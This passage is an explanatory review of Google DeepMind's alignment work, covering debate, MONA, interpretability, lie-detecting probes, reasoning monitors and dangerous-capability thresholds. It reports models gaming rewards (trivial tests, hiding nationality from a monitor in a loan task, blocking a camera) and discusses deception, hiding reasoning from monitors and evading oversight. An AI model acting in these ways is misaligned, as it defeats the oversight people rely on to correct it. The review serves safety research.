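The $O$ notation gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. For a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times the work of solving the problem. People answer a fixed number of questions however long the computation is, and the honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. This first theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved versions where judgements vary at random, and where the debaters have to find a solution before arguing for it.

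The main assumption is that the debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that people could check given enough time and care. The proofs therefore do not cover a correct hunch that nobody can break into steps. Human judgement also defines what counts as correct, so a mistake that people would make even after long reflection is treated as correct. Finally, the proofs concern the best possible strategies and do not show that training will find them.

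A dishonest debater may also be able to make the flaw in its argument very hard to find. *How to Avoid Debate* calls this the "obfuscated arguments problem". Alice might give a thousand-step argument for a false conclusion, and Bob might be sure that something is wrong with it without being able to name the step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem in 2025 with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they worked out conditions under which debates that keep splitting a claim into smaller ones stay reliable despite such arguments. A developer would need to know whether a given task meets those conditions.

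*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does without the second debater. Computer scientists have long known ways for one powerful but untrusted system to prove to a weak verifier that it has done a calculation correctly. The central theorems behind those methods fail in general when the calculation has to consult something like human judgement, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues had relied on competition between debaters. The 2026 paper extends efficient single-prover methods to such calculations.

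### Weak judges and strong debaters

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. In two studies, people who hadn't fully read a story judged short debates about it between other people, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Another, in 2024, had more success with language models as debaters. Nearly all of this work used the same reading task, in which the judge's only disadvantage was not having the text.

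*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate at DeepMind on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three reading tasks, only the debaters saw the article, but the judge could rely on a tool that verified their quotations. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and very hard science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so it was at a disadvantage only if it was less capable. The ninth task combined text and images. Every question had two possible answers, one of them correct.

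Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters. Four language models of different strengths stood in for human judges, and the strongest was also Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They also had the judges answer alone.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. That is a low bar, since the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with a judge working alone is more informative, because an oversight method should at least improve on no help.

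| Judge | Debate against judging alone, article hidden | Debate against judging alone, same information for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate again made no significant difference. On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself. Debate therefore helped mainly by giving judges information that the researchers had withheld, and it did little to make up for weaker reasoning.

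Debate looked better when the stronger system could choose its own answer, as it would in practice. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of reading questions, 84% of questions with equal information and 71% of questions with images. In consultancy, the judge found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent challenged the model, the judge caught far more of its wrong choices but also rejected a few more of its right ones.

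A hypothetical example shows why that trade can be worthwhile. Suppose the stronger system answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge in consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, so the judge decides 77 questions correctly but rewards 14 wrong answers. A judge in debate accepts 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so the judge decides 75 questions correctly but rewards only 8 wrong answers. If the verdicts are used to train the system, the debate judge reinforces fewer wrong answers.

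Longer debates didn't help the judges, and neither did having the debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts. Stronger debaters raised accuracy a little. Kenton and colleagues called the results weakly promising and named several reasons why they might understate or overstate the value of debate. Developers had trained the judges to answer questions directly, which may have put debate at a disadvantage. They had also trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side easier to beat. Above all, the researchers prompted the models to debate but did not train them to win, although debate is meant as a training method.

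Consultancy is nevertheless close to how people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In earlier experiments with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

### Can flawed raters avoid teaching deception?

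Wiblin raised a more basic objection with Shah, one he had also discussed with Ajeya Cotra. If raters hold a false belief, a model gets more reward for repeating it than for correcting it. After enough such cases, the model may learn to deceive people whenever that brings a reward. Better raters make these cases rarer but don't eliminate them.

Shah's first reply was that the model can sometimes explain the raters' mistake to them. For instance, a rater may think a fair coin is due for tails after five heads and give the correct answer a low rating. If a short explanation would change the rater's mind, developers should aim for a model that gives the explanation along with the right answer. Shah said this is the goal of proposals like debate.

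The 2024 experiment offers a test of this reply, though with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. So a good explanation may not change the verdict, even when the judge has read it.

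Shah accepted that some biases would probably survive any explanation. His second reply was that training with these biases might still produce a savvy model that really tries to help people but knows it has to "fudge the answers a little bit" in a few situations, because gradient descent would otherwise change it. Shah would count that as a win, but he did not predict it and told listeners to remain radically uncertain.

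This reply shows that flawed ratings don't necessarily produce a system that aims to deceive people in general. But a deceptive system could still earn the same ratings as the helpful one. Rater errors add to the problem by giving even the helpful system some practice in telling people what they want to hear.

Wiblin also asked about sceptics who think safety requires 100% reliability. Shah was aiming only for a system that doesn't intentionally deceive people, and the 8% of cases in which Sparrow failed could all be unintentional mistakes.

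### MONA and plans that people understand

Process-based feedback leaves a loophole when an AI system takes several actions in a row. Even if an overseer scores every step separately, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system on the sum of the scores. The system can therefore learn to take early actions that make it easier to score well on later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, tried to close this loophole in *MONA* (2025).

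At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") drops everything after the first term and adds an approval score:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

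Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn plans with many steps, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valid tests earn 1 point, passing them earns another, and the model's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones always. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 1$, thorough tests have an expected total of 1.6 and trivial ones 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the point for passing doesn't count towards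 the choice of tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 for expected usefulness and trivial ones 0.2, thorough tests total 1.5 and trivial ones 1.2, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

The actual models behaved similarly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote much better code.

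In the second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to nationality, which affected how the loans performed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in its notes in a form the monitor missed. In the third, an agent in a simple gridworld learned to block a camera and then score twice. MONA prevented both kinds of cheating without using a description of either. It also worked when the overseer's predictions were imprecise, but cheating over several steps could return if the approval score depended on what actually happened later.

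Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as flattering a user, and that the system still has a reason to make the overseer think well of a bad action. A model may also cheat over several steps because of traits it acquired in other training. MONA therefore still relies on a flawed rater, but the rater has to judge one action at a time instead of a whole scheme. Shah later predicted that systems will by default cheat only within the length of their training tasks. This prediction fits MONA well, since MONA cuts that length to one step.

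MONA also sacrifices more performance as systems become more capable. An expert overseer would have given AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol a poor score before it was played. A system trained with MONA won't learn strategies that people can't understand, whether they are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They meant it for much more capable systems, but a company in a race may be least willing to give up performance once it has those.

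### Tasks that people cannot check

DeepMind's experiments from Sparrow to MONA all used tasks whose results someone could check. The mathematics problems came with answers, the debates had a correct option, and MONA had better tests in reserve. Researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether oversight has worked, but nobody knows it for the tasks that motivated this work.

Sandwiching is a partial solution. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. With the model's help, the first group tries to match the experts, and researchers use the experts' answers to check whether it has succeeded. Kenton and colleagues used a simplified version, with known answers instead of experts and weaker language models instead of the first group. A key uncertainty they named is whether people will be able to follow and accurately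 judge the arguments of a superhuman AI.

Researchers can also measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and system widens, then extrapolate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites work from 2025 that estimates the probability of successful oversight from this gap. The widest gap in DeepMind's experiment was between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the weaker judge, Gemma 7B. With that pairing, debate didn't help on the reading tasks and hurt performance on tasks where judge and debaters had the same information. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was probably too weak to benefit much from any debate. People may one day be similarly weak relative to the systems they oversee.

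## Interpretability

The judge of a debate sees only what the two AI systems tell it. Interpretability researchers look inside the network to find out how it reached an answer, which would give people a second source of evidence when they can't follow a system's arguments. The strategy in the March 2023 post relied on interpretability to detect misaligned reasoning, and the post described interpretability as hard but not impossible.

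Shah told Wiblin and Harris that a trained network is in effect a program billions of lines long, in which each line only multiplies or adds numbers. Given enough time, anyone could work through it by hand and still have no idea why it produced its answer. Mechanistic interpretability sets a particularly high bar for an explanation, because researchers have to identify both the algorithm and the weights that carry out each part of it. Shah said he was excited about interpretability in general, not only this kind.

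Wiblin suggested that models were improving so quickly that interpretability would be far behind when the first dangerous one arrived. Shah was sympathetic to this if the aim was to recover a network's full algorithm, which he didn't expect anyone to achieve. But he thought partial understanding would still be useful. If researchers understand one small mechanism, they may be able to guess where it will fail and direct red-teaming there. If they understand a fifth of the neurons (the network's small internal units), they can show raters which ones contributed most to an answer. For example, a rater who sees a "pandemic" neuron activate during a question about religion has a reason to check the answer more closely.

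### Training against a warning or keeping it back

Interpretability might also reveal outright failures. Suppose researchers find a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear when a coding assistant makes a false claim, and the pattern appears in 40 of 1,000 test conversations. The developers can train the assistant until the pattern disappears, or they can leave it alone and treat the 40 cases as a reason not to release the model. Shah thought either use was sensible, but not both for the same pattern, since training might remove the pattern without stopping the false claims. A company with two independent signals could train against one and use the other to decide whether to release the model.

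Even an interpretability check that is held out of training becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a company retrains whenever the check flags a model and releases the first model that passes, it is selecting for models that pass, which is a weak form of training against the check.

Wiblin also proposed leaving such an alarm running after release, to block the model whenever its "lying part" became active. Shah said, "I feel scared of this." He argued that a company worried enough about a takeover to need the alarm should also worry that a misaligned system would find a way around it. This objection is much weaker when the model is cooperative and the alarm is there to catch users with bad intentions, which is how DeepMind eventually used one.

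### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Before 2023, researchers had mostly explained circuits, the internal mechanisms behind particular behaviours, in small models. One well-known circuit came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model that DeepMind had used for Sparrow, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023).

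Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The largest version chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did so 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as chance. The 7-billion version scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead, so it could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters. The researchers investigated only this last step of matching the correct answer to its letter.

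Chinchilla has 5,200 components spread evenly over 80 layers. Each layer contains 64 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a further block that processes each token separately. Because the model's output is essentially a scaled sum of what the components contribute, the researchers could calculate how much each one directly contributed to the score for the correct letter. They found that 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

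To check that these components cause the answer, the researchers used activation patching. They ran Chinchilla on two questions with different correct letters and copied the activity of the 45 components from one run into the other. This was enough to recover most of the model's accuracy on the question the activity came from.

The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads. As far as the researchers could tell, other heads first gather information from the text of the correct answer, and the correct letter heads then use it to find the matching letter in the list and copy it to the output. They appear to do this by representing something like "second item in a list", and the researchers could compress the relevant activity to three dimensions without making the heads perform worse.

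A head that tracks position in a list should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, their compressed description recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have explained. The mechanism seems to be partly general and partly specific to the usual letters. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla could barely do the task.

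The methods worked on a model about 600 times larger than that version of GPT-2, but their explanation of a very simple skill was incomplete. The gaps also appeared on unusual inputs, where a safety team would most need the explanation. Lieberum and colleagues expected these gaps to matter for predicting what the model would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

They had left out how Chinchilla knows the answer. A later project on how models recall facts ruled out some simple hypotheses but did not explain the computation as intended, as Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) acknowledged in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a review of the team's recent work.

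### Why a network suddenly generalises

The team's project on grokking used a much smaller network, with a single layer, trained on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around on a clock, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network first memorised its training examples and only later began to get new ones right, which is odd because by then it was already answering every training example correctly.

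Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, traced the change to a competition between two circuits. One memorises answers and the other carries out the general rule. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the first term penalises wrong or unconfident answers, and the second, called weight decay, penalises large weights. Once all the answers are right, the network can still reduce the first term by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights and increases the second. Training therefore gradually favours the circuit that gets the most confidence from the smallest weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, but if the general one is more efficient, it eventually takes over.

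Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule needs 900 units of weight however many examples there are, while memorising needs half a unit per example. Memorising 1,000 examples takes 500 units, so memorising is more efficient. Memorising 5,000 takes 2,500 units, so the rule is more efficient. The two are equal at 1,800 examples, the critical size.

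This led the researchers to predict a previously unreported effect, which they called "ungrokking". A network that had already learned the rule should go back to memorising if it was trained further on fewer examples than the critical size. In their experiments, performance on new examples dropped sharply once the dataset was small enough, and the final performance did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory also predicted. They also suspected that near the critical size a network might end up using both circuits, though their theory didn't strictly require this. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly settled at a middling accuracy.

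Correctly predicting new results is much better evidence for a theory than explaining known ones. The theory is still incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues guessed that some other effect of training then plays the same role. They also warned that the sudden jump in their network depends on it having no intermediate stage between memorising examples and learning the rule, whereas a realistic model contains many circuits learned at different speeds.

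That limits how useful the result is for alignment. The 2023 plan included predicting abrupt changes in a model's abilities, and a theory of grokking looked like a first step toward that. A year later, Shah and colleagues wrote that their hope of improving safety by understanding training better had "mostly not panned out". They thought the insights might still help people detect new capabilities, but decided to stop investing in such work because they had more promising things to do.

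### Bananas, sheds and what a model believes

The team also hoped that an AI doing serious harm would "know" that people don't want this. To use that knowledge, researchers need a way to read it. They can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, on statements they have labelled true or false. But they can't label statements whose truth they don't know, and those are the cases where they most need to read the model's knowledge.

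A technique called contrast-consistent search promised to do without labels. Researchers turn each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. A probe then assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for giving probabilities near one half. The technique was based on the hope that few things inside a model besides its knowledge would fit this pattern.

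Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the word "banana". Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is then $(h - h)^2 = 0$, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

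The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so the researchers tested whether it does. They gave Chinchilla film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. The technique worked well on the unmodified prompts. Then they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of them perfectly distinguished which word had been added. Two simpler techniques that also use no labels failed in the same way.

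In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion rather than the content of the review. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the probes still detected her opinion on texts related to that attitude.

These prompts were designed to mislead, and one model trained to follow instructions showed the effect as clearly only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. Shah and his colleagues later admitted that they fell short of their goal of showing that a model contains many different features resembling truth. They thought Chinchilla was probably too weak to have them. Their results are still a problem for anyone trying to build a lie detector this way. If a model can represent other people's beliefs, there are many wrong things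 the technique could find, and checking the result again requires questions to which people know the answer.

### The case against interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) that nearly anything people wanted to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, the researchers would most likely have used ordinary prompts to catch it.

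Segerie thought detecting deception was far out of reach. He cited alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer much help against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two. A deceptive model also might not be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. Hubinger had compared such a model to a factory robot, which has no plans for what to do if it finds itself in a jungle.

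Segerie was equally sceptical about listing everything a network represents and searching the list for danger. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous or may just be good at recognising guns. The properties that matter, such as being able to hack or knowing that it is an AI in training, come from many harmless parts working together. He also feared that interpretability could give people a false sense of control and help companies build more capable models.

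Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed. He replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it, so it is a mistake to demand a detailed story about the benefits of basic research. Segerie objected that this argument would justify any research at all, and he was right. Ngo's reply explains why interpretability might prove useful in unexpected ways, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide how many people to assign to the work.

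Shah gave a more practical defence in the same discussion, speaking for himself rather than for DeepMind. He saw the company's interpretability work mainly as a bet on "creating new affordances", meaning new things researchers can do to a model and then build into alignment techniques. This fits what he had told Wiblin and Harris about partial understanding. Later work could test this claim by checking whether a technique that uses a model's internals does better than one that doesn't.

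Hubinger objected to how Segerie had used his arguments. He thought detecting deception with interpretability was very hard, but that the alternatives were even harder. Another commenter agreed more with Segerie and pointed out that published explanations of parts of networks usually perform worse than much smaller models would, even though researchers pick the parts that are easiest to explain.

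In a later review of his own post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims had become incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible than he had thought. His main reason was progress on sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders and the change of course

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition. A network seems to represent many more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons, and each neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity $x$ as a sum of features from a long list:

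$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Each $d$ is the direction of one feature, each $f$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps almost all the $f$s at zero, so people have only a few features to interpret for any one piece of text. The more features the autoencoder may use at once, the better it reproduces the original activity and the harder its output is to interpret.

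By October 2024, according to Shah and colleagues, the interpretability team had focused deeply on sparse autoencoders. It had published two new designs that improved the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and people in blinded tests found the resulting features as easy to interpret as those from earlier designs. It had also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for every layer of two small Google models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The team chose these models because they were small enough for academics to run fairly easily but large enough to do interesting things.

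In 2025 the team tested whether the interpretable features found by sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those used in training. If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a detector built from those concepts should work well on unfamiliar requests. The detector did worse than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations. This result led the team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

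The outcome partly supports Segerie, because the simpler method performed better, as he would have expected. But that method also reads the model's internal activity, so the result is evidence only against an elaborate way of doing so.

Autoencoders have had some success elsewhere. A commenter on Segerie's post pointed to OpenAI's work on a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat for reward. The model showed no misalignment on OpenAI's main behavioural test, but a feature that the researchers had linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in the original model. This is close to the kind of warning Shah wanted to reserve for release decisions, since the behavioural test had not detected a problem. However, nobody had trained the model to hide anything from an autoencoder, so the finding provides little evidence about deliberately deceptive models.

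In late 2025 the team argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers choose a concrete safety problem, measure progress on it and use whatever method works best. Others were reaching similar conclusions. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, proposed judging interpretability by whether its insights lead to decisions and interventions outside the field. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* was more pessimistic about the original hope. It granted that a deceptive AI would probably find it much harder to fake its internal processes than its answers, but it rejected its author's earlier conclusion that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

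*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who take the new approach must do the extra work of studying a model's internals and still beat methods that skip this work. As a result, it argues, the research that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. This is a real long-term danger, because a method that will matter for superhuman systems may lose every comparison on today's systems. But researchers who reject such comparisons need another way to notice when they are wrong. An explanation that sounds convincing isn't enough, since several common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

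The clearest use of the pragmatic approach was on Gemini, Google's main model. In 2026 DeepMind researchers described probes that check Gemini's internal activity for signs that a user wants help with a cyberattack. Such probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute the activity anyway. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short requests often failed on very long ones, so the researchers had to redesign them. This kind of live monitoring scared Shah in 2023, but these probes are meant to detect misuse by users, so they don't conflict with his argument. They also don't bring the team much closer to catching a deceptive model.

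### Reading what the model writes

The team made more progress in detecting misaligned reasoning by reading the reasoning that models write down, a method that barely featured in the March 2023 plan. Segerie had recommended this in his 2023 post, since reading text is far easier than interpreting activations. Like Shah, he expected AI systems to do much of their planning in writing. He put the chance of this at about 60%, while the researcher whose hypothesis he was adopting put it at 20%. Hubinger was quite sceptical, because a model need not write out its deception legibly.

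In early 2023, however, a model's written reasoning was a poor guide to what it would do. Shah told Wiblin and Harris about a test in which small models had to avoid a certain word. The models reasoned sensibly that they should say something else, then said the word anyway. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. On hard problems these models depend on their written reasoning, much as a person depends on paper for a long multiplication, so it reveals more about how they reach their answers.

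In 2025 DeepMind researchers, including Shah, built on this difference between reasoning that a model needs and reasoning that merely accompanies an answer. They found that when a task was too hard to do without written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. This is encouraging because the most dangerous plans are probably also hard to carry out without written steps. However, future models may be able to do more without writing out their reasoning. And if a company trains a model to make its written reasoning look good, it can no longer rely on that reasoning as independent evidence.

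The break-in at Hugging Face showed how much investigators can learn this way. Two months later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. One decline doesn't make the method useless, but Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had released, and the method has to work on such models.

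When Shah spoke to Wiblin in December 2025, he counted interpretability among the problems that researchers can already work on with existing systems. They will need it more if models' written reasoning keeps becoming less informative. Probes are the best tool the team has found so far, but they need labelled examples. Google can collect any number of harmful requests, but nobody has confirmed examples of a deceptively aligned model's thoughts. Researchers would have to deliberately train models to deceive and hope that a probe built on those models also works on one that became deceptive on its own.

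## Dangerous capability evaluations

Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model is able to do, which researchers can find out even if they can't tell what its goals are. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that these evaluations are "not about alignment per se". A company can use them to learn whether its model could, for instance, talk people out of large sums of money, but running them doesn't make the model behave better. The results were meant to show how much protection that model needs.

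### When alignment has to be settled

Shah most wanted the evaluations to identify the point at which an AI system could plausibly take over the world if it tried, and to detect that a model was approaching that point a little before it got there. Until then, he thought companies could perhaps reasonably keep releasing models without much debate about whether they were aligned in the sense that matters for human survival. After that point, companies would need to have that debate before each release.

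This approach saves a lot of work, since nobody has to prove that a model is aligned if it is too weak to do serious harm. It also relies heavily on early warning, which is possible only if progress is gradual.

Wiblin suspected that GPT-4 could already persuade people to do many of the things on such lists, and he wondered whether anyone would be appropriately alarmed when a model crossed one of these lines. Shah's colleagues had not tested GPT-4. Their own models did not pass very convincingly, and Shah thought ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, had found much the same. Models could sometimes barely pass with human help.

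He attributed this partly to unreliability. The small models that wrote that they would not say a certain word, and then said it, were following a strong tendency to copy text, which is common in language models. One such mistake can ruin a long plan. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 8% of its attempts. At 99% it completes 61%, and at 99.9% it completes 95%. Someone who looks only at completed tasks would see almost no success for a long time and then a rapid rise, so a test meant to give early warning should also measure success on individual steps.

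Mary Phuong led one of DeepMind's early tests, a game called "Make-me-say". The model has to get a person to say a particular word without the person knowing that this is the aim. If the word were "umbrella", the model might ask about a coming holiday, mention the forecast and then ask what the person plans to pack. The game is harmless and easy to score, but a model that wins it regularly can steer a conversation towards a hidden goal.

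### Capability and alignment evaluations

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) came out two months after Shah recorded the interview and described how a company could build such tests into its decisions. Its 21 authors included Phuong and Dafoe from DeepMind and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper defined extreme risks as those of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption.

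They distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or it is misaligned. In line with Shah's order of work, a company that wanted to release such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it would behave as intended.

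Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities. Some are obviously harmful, such as attacking computer systems or helping to acquire weapons. Others, such as situational awareness, would mainly help a misaligned model evade oversight. The researchers expected the worst scenarios to combine several of these capabilities, and pointed out that a model doesn't need to have all of them itself, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply the missing ones.

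They thought alignment evaluations would be the hardest to build. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. They suggested testing models in as many settings as possible, staging opportunities for them to misbehave, and examining their internal workings. Researchers don't yet know how to run alignment evaluations, so the capability evaluations they can run mostly show when alignment evaluations will be needed.

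The results were supposed to affect training first. Before a large training run, a company would test weaker models and try to forecast the new model's abilities, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If a half-trained coding assistant could already insert bugs that reviewers miss, the company might pause the run, find out where the ability came from and change the training data, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues warned against changes that improve the score without dealing with the cause.

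A company could respond to bad results before deployment by holding the model back or restricting who can use it. Even with good results, it would release the model gradually and keep testing, since users find new uses for a model and developers attach new tools to it. Using a powerful model inside the company might require tests too. Shevlane and colleagues also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a fixed launch date.

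DeepMind then ran a broad set of capability tests on its own Gemini 1.0 models, which Phuong and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). *ANCHOR* (2026), a later paper on testing AI agents, lists the areas tested as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself), self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In October 2024, Shah and colleagues called this the broadest published set of such tests and said they ran it regularly on new models. They considered the tests of Gemini 1.5 sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

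### From tests to thresholds

Google DeepMind tried to connect evaluation results to company decisions in its Frontier Safety Framework, whose first version appeared on 17 May 2024. That version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Version 2.0, in February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, and version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation.

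Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For example, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Each critical level has a lower alert threshold, which is meant to give enough warning that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment.

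How far the alert threshold should be below the dangerous level depends on the speed of progress. Suppose that a score of 80 is dangerous, and that the company sets the alert at 60, tests every four months and needs two months to prepare safeguards. If scores rise by 3 points a month, a series of models that scores just under 60 at one test will reach about 72 by the next and 78 by the time the safeguards are ready. If scores rise by 4 points a month, it will reach about 84 by then, and the safeguards will be too late. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

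Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" levels for less severe but still significant risks. One of them concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can find and use details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then has to assess the risk of misalignment periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses. It can accept that risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to be inclined to undermine human control. This level is the part of the framework closest to the indicator Shah described in 2023, because reaching it requires Google to assess the model's alignment.

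In other respects, the framework requires less than Shevlane and colleagues proposed. They wanted developers to delay or stop training when results were worrying. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches one of these levels needs safeguards against misuse or misalignment before release, and in some cases before sensitive internal use. For further development, Google requires adequate security around the model's weights but not these safeguards.

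Google may also take other companies' models into account. If a rival's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing another one adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for any single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but found the new section on governance thin. It also criticised the framework for still relying on Google's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

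### What the tests found in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for all the areas the framework covered that November. The model reached none of the critical levels.

| Area | Main result for Gemini 3 Pro | Position |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally too little that was new or complete | Below the alert threshold |
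| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first set; none of 13 in the second set from start to finish | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level |
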